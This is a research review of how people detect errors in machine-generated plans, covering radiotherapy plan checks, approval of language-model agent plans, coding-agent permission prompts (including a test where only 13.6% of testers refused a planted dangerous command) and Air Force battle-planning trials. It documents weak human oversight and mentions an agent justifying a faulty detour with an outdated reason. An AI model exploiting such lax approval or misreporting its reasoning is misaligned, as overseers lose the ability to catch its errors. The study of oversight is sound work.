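An AutoCAMS diagnosis is much easier to check than most plans. It names a single fault, which the operator can confirm or rule out with a few readings, and the diagnosis determines the repair. If the operator approves the wrong repair, the alarm is still red a minute later.

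Longer plans require more checking. The ready-made emergency landing plans that Pritchett described contained 13 or 14 actions. If each action needed two to four readings, a pilot would have to open 26 to 56 of them. In the first of the 2012 experiments, people completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91% for the most complex, so they might well miss more checks in a plan of that length.

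Checking each step separately may not be enough either, because an action can be reasonable on its own but wrong after the one before it. A plan with a missing step or the wrong goal may not contradict any reading. Comparing the plan with alternatives doesn't always help, since even pilots who worked out other routes around the storms sometimes chose the poor route the machine proposed.

Longer plans also make it harder for researchers to tell why someone missed an error. The AutoCAMS researchers had a list of the readings each diagnosis required, so they could distinguish people who hadn't looked at those readings from people who had looked but hadn't noticed the error. A checklist can provide a similar list for plans that follow a familiar pattern, as in radiotherapy. For an unfamiliar plan, people may not agree on which evidence a reviewer needed to look at.

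## Clinicians checking automatically generated radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy plans are long, but those for the same kind of cancer are similar, so clinics can list in advance what a reviewer should check. A plan starts from a CT scan with outlines of the tumour and the healthy organs around it. It includes the prescription, which is the total radiation dose, measured in gray (Gy), and the number of sessions. It also sets the beams' angles and shapes and maps the dose each part of the body will receive. Before treatment, a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, judges whether the outlines and dose suit the patient. A medical physicist checks that the plan matches the prescription, that the beams aim at the right point, and that the technical details are correct. Two guidance documents from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) list 135 and 44 items for this check,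 according to *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*.

Unlike the students in most of the vehicle experiments, radiotherapy staff review complete plans as part of their job, and software now produces some of those plans.

### Five planted errors in ten plans

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a program from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, intended for clinics with few resources. It takes a patient's CT scan and prescription, outlines the organs and produces a treatment plan. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a checklist would help people find errors in the program's plans.

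Eight physicists from the centre first reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained planted errors:

- The plan treated the wrong side of the body.
- The software had not identified the isocentre, the point at which the beams aim.
- The dose did not cover the target correctly.
- The whole dose was too high or too low, which physicists call a normalisation error.
- A reference point was in the wrong place.

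Two weeks later, the physicists reviewed ten new plans with a similar mix of errors, this time using a 90-item checklist. Most found it too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it with 14 senior residents, who were physicists in training. Each resident reviewed ten plans, which again contained five errors, either with or without the checklist.

| | Errors found without the checklist | Errors found with the checklist |
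|---|---|---|
| Physicists (the same 8 people both times) | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Residents (8 without, 6 with) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The difference was statistically significant for the physicists (p = 0.02) but not for the residents (p = 0.08). The residents' results are compatible with no benefit, or with each resident finding almost two more of the five errors.

Most participants (83%) said they took less than 30 minutes per plan, and they reported that the checklist did not change how long they took. These were their own estimates, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

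Nealon and colleagues don't report how many false alarms reviewers raised on the sound plans, so the checklist may only have made reviewers quicker to object to any plan.

The physicists' improvement seems to have come entirely from two kinds of error. The number who noticed the normalisation error rose from two of eight to six, and the number who noticed the poor target coverage rose from four to all eight. If each set of plans contained one error of each kind, these two increases account for all eight extra errors found. For the other three kinds combined, the physicists found 21 of 24 errors both times, which left only three that the checklist could have helped them find.

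### Could practice explain the improvement?

The physicists always used the checklist second, after they had reviewed ten of the program's plans and become familiar with its reports. They had also found several errors in the first set, which gave them good reason to expect more in the second. Everyone reviewed the same set of plans second, and its errors may have been easier to spot. The researchers could have controlled for these effects by giving half the physicists the checklist first and varying which set of plans came first.

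Practice can't explain the residents' results, because the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the checklist and each resident did all the reviews in one session. But some of those assigned the checklist dropped out, leaving only six. If those who left were less conscientious, the checklist would look more useful than it was.

The two experiments have different weaknesses and found similar gains, of 20 and 17 percentage points. The checklist probably helps, but the true gain could be much smaller.

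### An error a checklist exposes and one it misses

Suppose a doctor prescribes 60 Gy and the software scales the plan to deliver 54 Gy. The beams come from the right directions, and the dose falls away around the tumour as it should, because scaling changes every dose in the same proportion. A physicist who looks mainly at the pattern of the dose may miss the error. A checklist item that requires comparing the planned dose with the prescription makes it obvious.

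An error in the safety margin is much harder to detect. Patients and their organs move a little, so clinicians add a margin around the target and plan to treat the larger volume. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) generated automatic plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. In four of these, they entered a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the clinic's standard for the prostate, which was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm in other directions.

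The standard also required at least 98% of the volume inside the margin to receive 57 Gy or more. In the plans with wrong margins, the median dose by this measure was 59.0 Gy, comfortably above the minimum. But the software had calculated it for a volume that was too small, and the figure for the correct volume was 56.2 Gy, which fails the standard. A reviewer with a checklist item about target coverage would see 59.0 Gy and mark the item as passed. Pilots using the emergency landing planner had the same difficulty, because the program checked its path against its own wrong model of the aircraft.

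A separate item about margins would at least get people to look at them. Five physicists reviewed Court and colleagues' plans in their usual way and could refer to the standard margins and each patient's prescription. Two never commented on margins and missed all four errors.

The other three caught every wrong margin, but they also objected to many correct ones.

| | Wrong margins flagged, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged, out of 16 | Chance of catching all 4 by flagging that many plans at random |
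|---|---|---|---|
| First physicist | 4 | 14 | 63% |
| Second physicist | 4 | 11 | 28% |
| Third physicist | 4 | 6 | 4% |

Only the third physicist's results suggest much ability to tell wrong margins from right ones. The first physicist flagged 18 of the 20 plans, so catching all four errors is very weak evidence of that ability.

The physicists knew what the margins should be but had trouble measuring them. Two used an on-screen ruler, which is awkward for a three-dimensional shape when the error is only a few millimetres. Another rebuilt the margins in the clinic's planning software, which draws them slightly differently from the program that made the plans, so correct margins could look wrong.

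Court and colleagues tried two ways of helping the reviewers. They included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the outline's name in half the plans, but the physicists seem to have paid little attention to the names. In a further round, the reviewers also had a reference outline for comparison, but they raised just as many false alarms.

The physicists did much better with prescriptions than with margins. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The 80% is rough, because the paper reports three wrong prescriptions in its text but two in its table of cases. The difference is still large, which makes sense because checking a prescription only requires comparing two numbers.

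Court and colleagues suggest that the software fill in each clinic's standard margins and warn users who change them. They haven't tested this, but it seems more promising than another checklist item, because it would stop many wrong margins from reaching the reviewer.

### Planted errors and incident records

These experiments involved few people and a single program, so it helps to know how many errors physicists catch in other plans. Two studies from largely the same research group found quite different results.

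In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) examined three years of reports on potentially serious near misses at one institution. They identified 180 errors that the physicist's review had caught or could have caught. Of these, 125 had gone through the review, and the physicist caught 47 of those 125, or 38%.

In the second study, *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues planted 17 errors in six mock patient charts and asked eight physicists to review them. The physicists caught 67% of the errors (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). They caught 92% of the errors in which the planned dose differed from the prescription. Nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, but only about six people reviewed that chart.

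People made most of the plans in these studies, so the results can't show whether automation makes errors harder to catch, but they do provide a rough baseline. Without a checklist, MD Anderson's physicists caught 68% of the errors in automatic plans, almost the same share as in the mock charts, though the errors were different.

Part of the gap between 38% and 67% probably comes from what people report. Suppose 100 errors reach a physicist, who catches 60, for a true detection rate of 60%. The physicist reports 30 of them and quietly fixes the rest. Colleagues later discover and report 35 of the 40 that got through. The records then contain 30 catches and 35 misses, which suggests a detection rate of 46%. If the physicist instead reports all 60 catches, and colleagues discover and report only 10 of the misses, the records suggest a rate of 86%.

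Incident records can therefore make review look worse or better than it is, so estimates vary. An earlier analysis of incidents, *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, estimated that the physicist's review catches 63% of errors and that seven different checks used together would catch 97%, so a clinic doesn't have to rely on the physicist alone.

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can easily calculate the detection rate. But that rate could depend heavily on which errors they choose. Gopan and colleagues addressed this sensibly in the 2018 study by using incident records, which are good evidence of what goes wrong in a clinic, to select frequent and serious errors. Planted errors are better than records for measuring how often people notice mistakes.

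### Do people search harder when they know it is a test?

Reviewers in an experiment may be more careful than they would be at work. Half the plans in the checklist study contained errors, and participants had training videos about the errors that could occur. In a clinic, a physicist may check many sound plans before seeing one with a serious fault, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when they are rare.

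In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped faulty plans, unannounced, into a hospital's weekly meetings where doctors review one another's treatment plans. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

Chera, Potters and Marks (2020) point out in an editorial on the study, *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, that more and more of the senior doctors learned about the secret test as it went on. The detection rate was 33% in the first five weeks and 73% in the last four. This is the best available evidence that people search harder when they know about a test, but it isn't conclusive, because the faulty plans in the later weeks may have been easier to spot.

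The doctors also caught 75% of the faulty plans in the first half hour of a meeting but only 25% in the last half hour. They spent an average of 75 seconds on each case, and some people left early. Most of the faulty plans were for palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms, and the doctors may have thought these plans needed less scrutiny. The 55% detection rate may therefore be lower than the rate for other patients.

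Reviewers can catch errors even when they don't know they are being tested. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), participants believed they were evaluating how easy the Radiation Planning Assistant was to use. Five radiation therapists, who operate the treatment machines, each reviewed 15 CT scans, three of which had problems. Four caught all three, while the fifth pointed out every problem aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway.

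Physicists in the same study did badly at checking outlines. The researchers had deleted ten slices from one outline, which left visible gaps, and the program's report included a warning about large edits. None of the four physicists noticed the gaps. They said they weren't used to being responsible for outlines, which are normally the doctor's job. A second reviewer adds little if they assume someone else has already done the check.

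If testing makes people more careful, hospitals could use it for that purpose. Talcott and colleagues suggest shortening the meetings and routinely inserting faulty plans into them. Clinics would have to make very sure they removed these plans before anyone used one on a patient. AAPM (2024) describes training in which physicists practise on plans with simulated errors, because they may check several real plans before encountering a significant problem.

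### Correcting an outline drawn by software

Clinicians often correct part of a plan instead of rejecting all of it, especially when software has drawn the outlines. The result then depends on whether they notice a problem and how far they move the lines.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, studied how doctors correct targets drawn by software for patients with bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so some clinics have software redraw the target on a new scan at each session, and a doctor then corrects it. Thirteen doctors corrected targets that different algorithms had drawn for the same scans, without knowing which algorithm had drawn each one. The researchers concentrated on 13 places where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks, such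 as bone, to work out where the target's edge should be.

On average, about 70% of the original error remained after doctors edited the outlines, so a line that was 10 mm off would end up about 7 mm off. The best doctor left 43% of the error, and at least one removed essentially none of it. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that was further from the correct position before editing was also the further one afterwards. Doctors with more than two years' experience did moderately better than those with less.

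This is some of the clearest evidence of anchoring in any plan-review experiment. The same doctor, looking at the same anatomy, drew the target in a different place depending on what the software had proposed. The doctors usually made larger changes to the worse outline (119 of 169 comparisons), so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. Their changes went in the right direction but were too small.

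Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since staying close to the proposed line is a fair guess when a doctor can't see exactly where the target ends. The researchers picked places where the algorithms disagreed, so the 70% may not apply to easier parts of an outline. The experiment also had no comparison group that drew the target from scratch.

A generous margin can compensate for much of the error that remains after doctors' corrections. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the small regions the researchers tested would have received too little radiation, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. These regions typically made up 1.4% of the target, so the effect on a patient may be slight. But clinics that adopt this technique hope to use smaller margins to spare healthy tissue, which would leave less room for errors that doctors don't fully correct.

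In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs in 15 patients by hand, and two months later edited outlines that software had drawn for the same patients. Agreement between the two doctors on the target rose from 0.78 with hand-drawn outlines to 0.89 with edited ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But for the target and the rectum, the edited outlines were generally no closer to an expert panel's version than the hand-drawn ones. Two people who start from the same drawing tend to agree even if the drawing is wrong, so better agreement doesn't prove better accuracy.

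People may also edit less as they get used to the software. In *Detecting Automation Bias*, Doolan compared four therapists' corrections with those the clinic had made when it first tested its outlining program. Three of the four were now correcting less. After Doolan presented these findings, one therapist began making much larger corrections. With only four therapists, this is weak evidence, and larger corrections are not necessarily better.

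Automatic outlines are hard to check partly because they look finished. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of the technology, proposes marking the areas where the software is least confident, so that doctors know where to look. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, four oncologists edited prostate outlines with and without such markings, which saved three of them one to two minutes per patient. The outlines needed little editing, so the time saved doesn't show that the markings help people find serious errors. Like the confidence labels on vehicle plans, the markings could also draw attention away from places where the software is confident but wrong.

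## Users approving plans written by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plan for almost any request, so reviewers usually have no checklist like those used in radiotherapy. An agent built on a language model can then carry out the plan using software tools, for example to pay a bill or delete files.

Two studies from 2025 measured how well people judge these plans. They used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the plans probably had more faults, and cruder ones, than users would see now. More recent evidence comes mainly from coding agents, where companies can count how often users approve requests but usually don't know how often users should have approved them.

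### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each person handled six simulated tasks: making two currency trades, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were correct and three were imperfect.

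Four groups of 60 to 64 people took part. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome.

Few people doubted the imperfect plans. He et al. report "calibrated trust", the share of people whose answer about whether they trusted the plan matched its quality. For the imperfect plans, it ranged from 3% to 27% across the groups. In the groups that could edit, this includes people who repaired the plan and then rightly trusted it. In the two groups that couldn't edit, it includes only people who withheld trust, and it ranged from 3% to 21%.

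On average, those two groups distrusted about 13% of the imperfect plans and about 13% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity (d') was therefore about zero, so by the researchers' standard they couldn't tell the two kinds of plan apart.

People in these groups also had little reason to judge the plans carefully, because the plan went ahead whatever they answered, and the 5 pence bonus rewarded a high-quality plan or a correct result, not an accurate judgement. They might read more carefully if rejecting a plan could stop a payment from their own bank account.

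### Two currency trades in one step

The currency task shows how a plan can cover everything in the request and still fail. The user asked the assistant to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and then to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan had two main steps:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions. Under this heading, the plan listed the purchase of euros and the sale of dollars, each with its own details.

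The software turned each main step into a single action. It logged in, bought the euros and stopped without selling the dollars, because buying the euros had used up the second step's one action. The plan had a line for confirming the sale. To fix the plan, a user had to split the second step in two.

The tutorial had explained that each main step should contain only one action, so this was an embedded error. But a reader who compared the plan with the request would have found both trades, in the right amounts. Only someone who remembered the rule and counted the actions under each main step would have noticed the error. Pilots similarly missed the deleted altitude restrictions on the Boeing 757 unless they knew how the flight computer handled a change of runway.

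Of the 121 people who could edit the plan, about 14 ended up with both trades. Nobody in the other groups did, including those who approved each action, because they could not add a missing one.

People noticed the omission more easily once the agent had finished. A missing trade is easier to spot in a list of two completed actions than in a plan of 15 lines. Among those who could neither edit the plan nor intervene, 11% distrusted the plan, and 48% distrusted the result after seeing what the agent had done. About half of this group still trusted the result, although the agent had completed only half of the request.

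### When trust in an imperfect plan was reasonable

The credit card plan had a different fault. The user gave only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step for looking up the full number. He and colleagues judged that the agent couldn't complete the task correctly without that step, but it succeeded in 78% of their fully automatic runs, perhaps because it often added the step itself.

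The table compares trust with results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene.

| Task | Researchers' verdict on the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Imperfect | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card bill | Imperfect | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | Imperfect | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
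| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

The question was whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome. The people who trusted the credit card plan were right about this more than three-quarters of the time, so it is hard to call their trust a failure of review, although the study counts all of them as miscalibrated.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users couldn't catch this error by reading the plan, because the agent made it later. People who reviewed each action succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who didn't.

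The range of 3% to 27% mixes several things. The currency trades are the clearest case of people trusting a plan that was bound to fail. In the TV repair task, the plan ended with a step for notifying the user, which matched none of the agent's tools, and in the researchers' sample run the agent submitted the repair request a second time. People trusted that plan too much, since it worked less than half the time, but they would have needed to know the list of tools to see why it failed.

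Across the six tasks, trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. People seem to have applied a general opinion of the assistant to whatever plan they saw.

### How editing damaged good plans

He and colleagues expected that editing plans, like debugging, would make people more critical as they looked for things to fix. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. The researchers scored each finished plan from 1 to 5.

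| Task | Original plan | Edited, agent then ran alone | Edited, user then approved each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Users' edits improved only the currency plan. They made the three correct plans and the TV repair plan worse. For the alarms, the worse plans also led to worse results, with the agent succeeding in 75% and 82% of runs after editing, compared with 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit.

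Part of this comes from the scoring. A plan that starts with 5 out of 5 can't improve, so even harmless-looking changes can only leave its score the same or lower it. But changing a sound plan is an incorrect rejection, and the lower success rate for the alarms shows that some of these changes did harm as well as taking time.

People used the delete-step button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined. Deleting a line is an easy way to shorten a plan that seems too long, but the line may contain a detail the agent needs. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed". Others edited very little. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

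Editing also made the work more demanding and frustrating, and people who edited were less confident in their plans. People who could edit were no better calibrated than those who couldn't, so their lower confidence was no better a guide to which plans were bad.

The editors had just learned an unfamiliar format, including a rule about main steps specific to this software. Someone who knows what an agent does with each line would probably do less damage, so these results don't show that people should avoid editing machine-written plans. The study also doesn't test whether it helps to write a plan before seeing the model's, because no group did so.

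Better tools might help people fix one part of a plan without introducing errors elsewhere. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that draws a plan as a diagram of linked subtasks. A user can ask the model to rewrite only selected subtasks, leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. The user can also run one subtask and check its output before running the others. In the currency task, that would have shown a single purchase where the user expected two trades. The researchers tried the planner with only 13 volunteers from an industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models daily, so the study can't indicate how many errors ordinary users would catch.

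### Explanations that gave away the answer

In the second study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. They could check each plan completely from what was on the screen by following the robot from room to room and seeing whether each move was possible and whether every ball ended up in the right place.

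Some plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of moves, and these were all correct. The others came from GPT-4o, a more capable model than GPT-3.5-turbo, and half of them were wrong. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners.

| Planner | Average score out of 2 | When people accepted or rejected the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | Before learning whether it was correct |
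| GPT-4o | 1.52 | Before learning whether it was correct |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 1.76 | After reading the explanation |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 1.38 | After the model had rewritten part of the plan |

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more accurate, and the difference between 1.52 and 1.76 is statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the explanations stated whether the plan was correct. People read something like "This plan is wrong because the robot misses the steps of moving ball4" before deciding whether to accept a faulty plan.

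The comparison is therefore between people who had to find the fault and people who had just read what it was, so it provides almost no evidence about whether explanations help reviewers detect errors. More surprisingly, people who were given the answer still got 12% of their decisions wrong, perhaps because they weren't reading closely or didn't believe the explanation.

The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, knowing which plans were faulty. A language model that could reliably produce such an explanation could use it to correct the plan before anyone saw it. But a model that makes a mistake is likely to explain the plan as if it were right, as the convoy agent did when it cited an outdated hazard as its reason for a detour.

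The score for GPT-4o's plans alone is more useful. Someone who accepted all of them would have scored 1, and people scored higher, so they caught some of the faulty ones. The classical planner's plans were all correct, and people scored 1.76 on them, so they refused about 12% of sound plans. If they refused GPT-4o's sound plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. This is a rough estimate from very few decisions per person, but it suggests people did far better than in the everyday tasks, probably because they could check every step against the rooms and balls.

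In refinement, people picked one of two lines as a starting point, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there, with no guarantee that the new version was better. The average score of 1.38 was lower than for the plain model, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). People were also judging different plans, since the model had changed them.

Trust rose slightly after refinement, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and fell slightly for the plain model, but neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected. This is plausible, and it would matter for anyone who asks a chatbot to recheck a plan and then checks the plan less carefully themselves. But people who used the plain model had just learned that half of the plans were wrong, while those who refined a plan got no such feedback. That difference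 alone could explain why trust moved in opposite directions.

### Does polished writing lower people's guard?

Language models produce tidy, confident text whether or not the content is right. He et al. think this is a likely reason for the misplaced trust in their study. All the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant said, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". They also cite fact-checking research in which convincing explanations from a language model led people to rely on it when it was wrong.

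Their experiment can't test whether people judged plans by appearance, because every plan was equally polished. People would trust good and bad plans equally if they judged by appearance, but also if they read the plans carefully, compared them with the request, and found nothing missing. In the currency task, a careful reader who forgot the rule about main steps would have approved the plan even if the model had written it in broken English.

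The robot study is weak evidence against a strong effect of wording. The researchers converted the classical planner's output into ordinary sentences, so people read natural language from both planners. They still trusted the classical planner much more (5.7 compared with 4.0 out of 7), even in ratings they gave before learning whether the current plan was correct. Some of this gap comes from what they had learned about each planner's previous plan. Still, when people could check the content, they noticed that one planner was better despite the similar wording.

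Researchers could test this directly by giving one group the currency plan in its numbered format and another group the same steps as rough notes, with the two trades still under one heading. They would need to do the same with a correct plan, to distinguish closer reading from a general distrust of untidy plans. They could also vary length separately from polish, since a 15-line plan for two trades may discourage checking whether or not it is polished.

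### What an approval rate leaves out

Coding agents write and run software for a developer. Many ask permission before running a command, and some first present a plan for the whole task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans.

People may review plans more carefully than commands. A plan arrives once per task and concerns what the user wants, which they know a lot about. Permission requests can arrive dozens of times in a session, and most are for routine commands.

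But neither figure measures how many errors people miss. If p is the share of proposals that are faulty, H the share of faulty ones that people refuse, and F the share of sound ones they refuse, the overall refusal rate is pH + (1 − p)F. Anthropic's figure for plans, 39%, is this overall rate. Since p, H and F are all unknown, reviewers who catch most faulty plans could produce the same figure as reviewers who catch few.

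| Out of 100 plans | Skilled reviewer, many faults | Reviewer who guesses, many faults | Fussy reviewer, few faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Faulty plans refused | 36 | 16 | 9 |
| Sound plans refused | 3 | 23 | 30 |
| All plans refused | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Faulty plans approved | 4 | 24 | 1 |

A user may also refuse a good plan because reading it gave them a better idea. Approving 97% of commands would show excellent judgement if the 3% that people refused were the only unsafe ones.

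Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out how often people approve bad commands. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Given the sample size, the refusal rate among similar people is likely between about 12% and 16%.

This is one of the lowest detection rates in any of the experiments on reviewing a machine's proposals. The experiment was also the closest to a workplace in how rarely bad requests appeared. Each tester saw only one among many ordinary requests, whereas participants in the vehicle experiments often saw a faulty plan every few minutes. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

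That decline looks like complacency, and it fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. But some of the decline may reflect which people reached 50 requests. People who click quickly get through more requests, so they may have been more likely to see the dangerous command late, and they might have missed it early too.

The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to reject a destructive command. Developers working on their own projects might do better, or they might do worse because they are absorbed in the work.

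Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic filter, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only 14%. This gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is incomplete without the number of safe commands that the filter and the testers refused. If the testers refused safe commands at the 3% rate of ordinary users, their d' would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would mean that they could only weakly tell dangerous commands from safe ones and leaned strongly towards approval.

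The 13.6% comes from single commands, which are easier to check than a plan with many steps, so it isn't a detection rate for plans. But people may read plans more closely because they see fewer plans than commands.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Developers' own accounts fit the idea that their attention varies with what they are reviewing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

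Some of this is probably sensible. Letting an agent list the files in a folder without scrutiny is less risky than letting it delete them, and "at least one type" is an easy threshold to meet. But reviewing the finished code won't reveal everything the agent did to produce it. For example, the code may show no sign that the agent read a file of passwords.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who didn't. We might expect the opposite if knowing about failures made people careful. Perhaps heavier users hear about more incidents and also have more requests to approve. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers rather than a representative sample, so it can't settle this.

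Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted it more often. These users may have shifted from checking before they approve to checking while the agent works, which would look like a decline in oversight if it were measured by approval rate.

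Even developers who look closely may check the wrong thing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they had difficulty reviewing agent-written code and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The tests may not cover the fault, as with the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on permission prompts that asking for approval doesn't ensure that the developer knows what the proposed action would do.

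### Battle plans from the US Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has tested AI tools that generate courses of action for military staff, such as which aircraft and weapons to use against a set of targets, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force has discussed the risk of errors from language models in these trials, but its published accounts don't include the number of tools that used one.

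After the second trial, in July 2025, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the machine's plans were viable. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle, along the lines of choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude didn't say how many plans had errors.

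The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, in which the software was about as accurate as humans. It reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

Both accounts could be right, because the human standard may not have been very high. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that only 48% of the plans people made in the third trial were viable and tactically valid. The best machine-generated solutions reached 97%. That advantage is large, but it describes the best tool rather than a typical one. The simulation also didn't fully include the weather, which the general's example was about, so the 97% may not reflect errors of that kind.

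The volume of plans makes review difficult whatever the error rate. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute each, reviewing 6,000 solutions would take a person 100 hours. If 30% were invalid, as with the tool above, 1,800 of them would be bad. Staff would have to rely on the software to choose the few they review, and a fault in how it ranked the plans could hide better ones.

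When a tool is right 97% of the time, faults are so rare that most of the plans users reject could be correct. Staff whose own plans fail half the time may also struggle to recognise the machine's few faulty plans, although judging a finished plan is easier than making one in 19 minutes.

The published results don't report how often staff caught unworkable plans. In the second trial, researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload. In a larger trial in May 2026, operators served as expert evaluators and looked for weaknesses in the tools' logic, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, but the results describe speed and the number of options. *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026) covered that trial while the analysis was still under way. Henley's later *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*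 mentions human-factors data but gives no detection rate.

The Air Force may already have much of the data it needs to calculate how often operators catch unworkable plans. Someone must have judged each of one tool's plans to report that 97% were viable. If the researchers also recorded which plans the operators accepted, they could compare the two records and count the unworkable plans accepted and the viable ones rejected.
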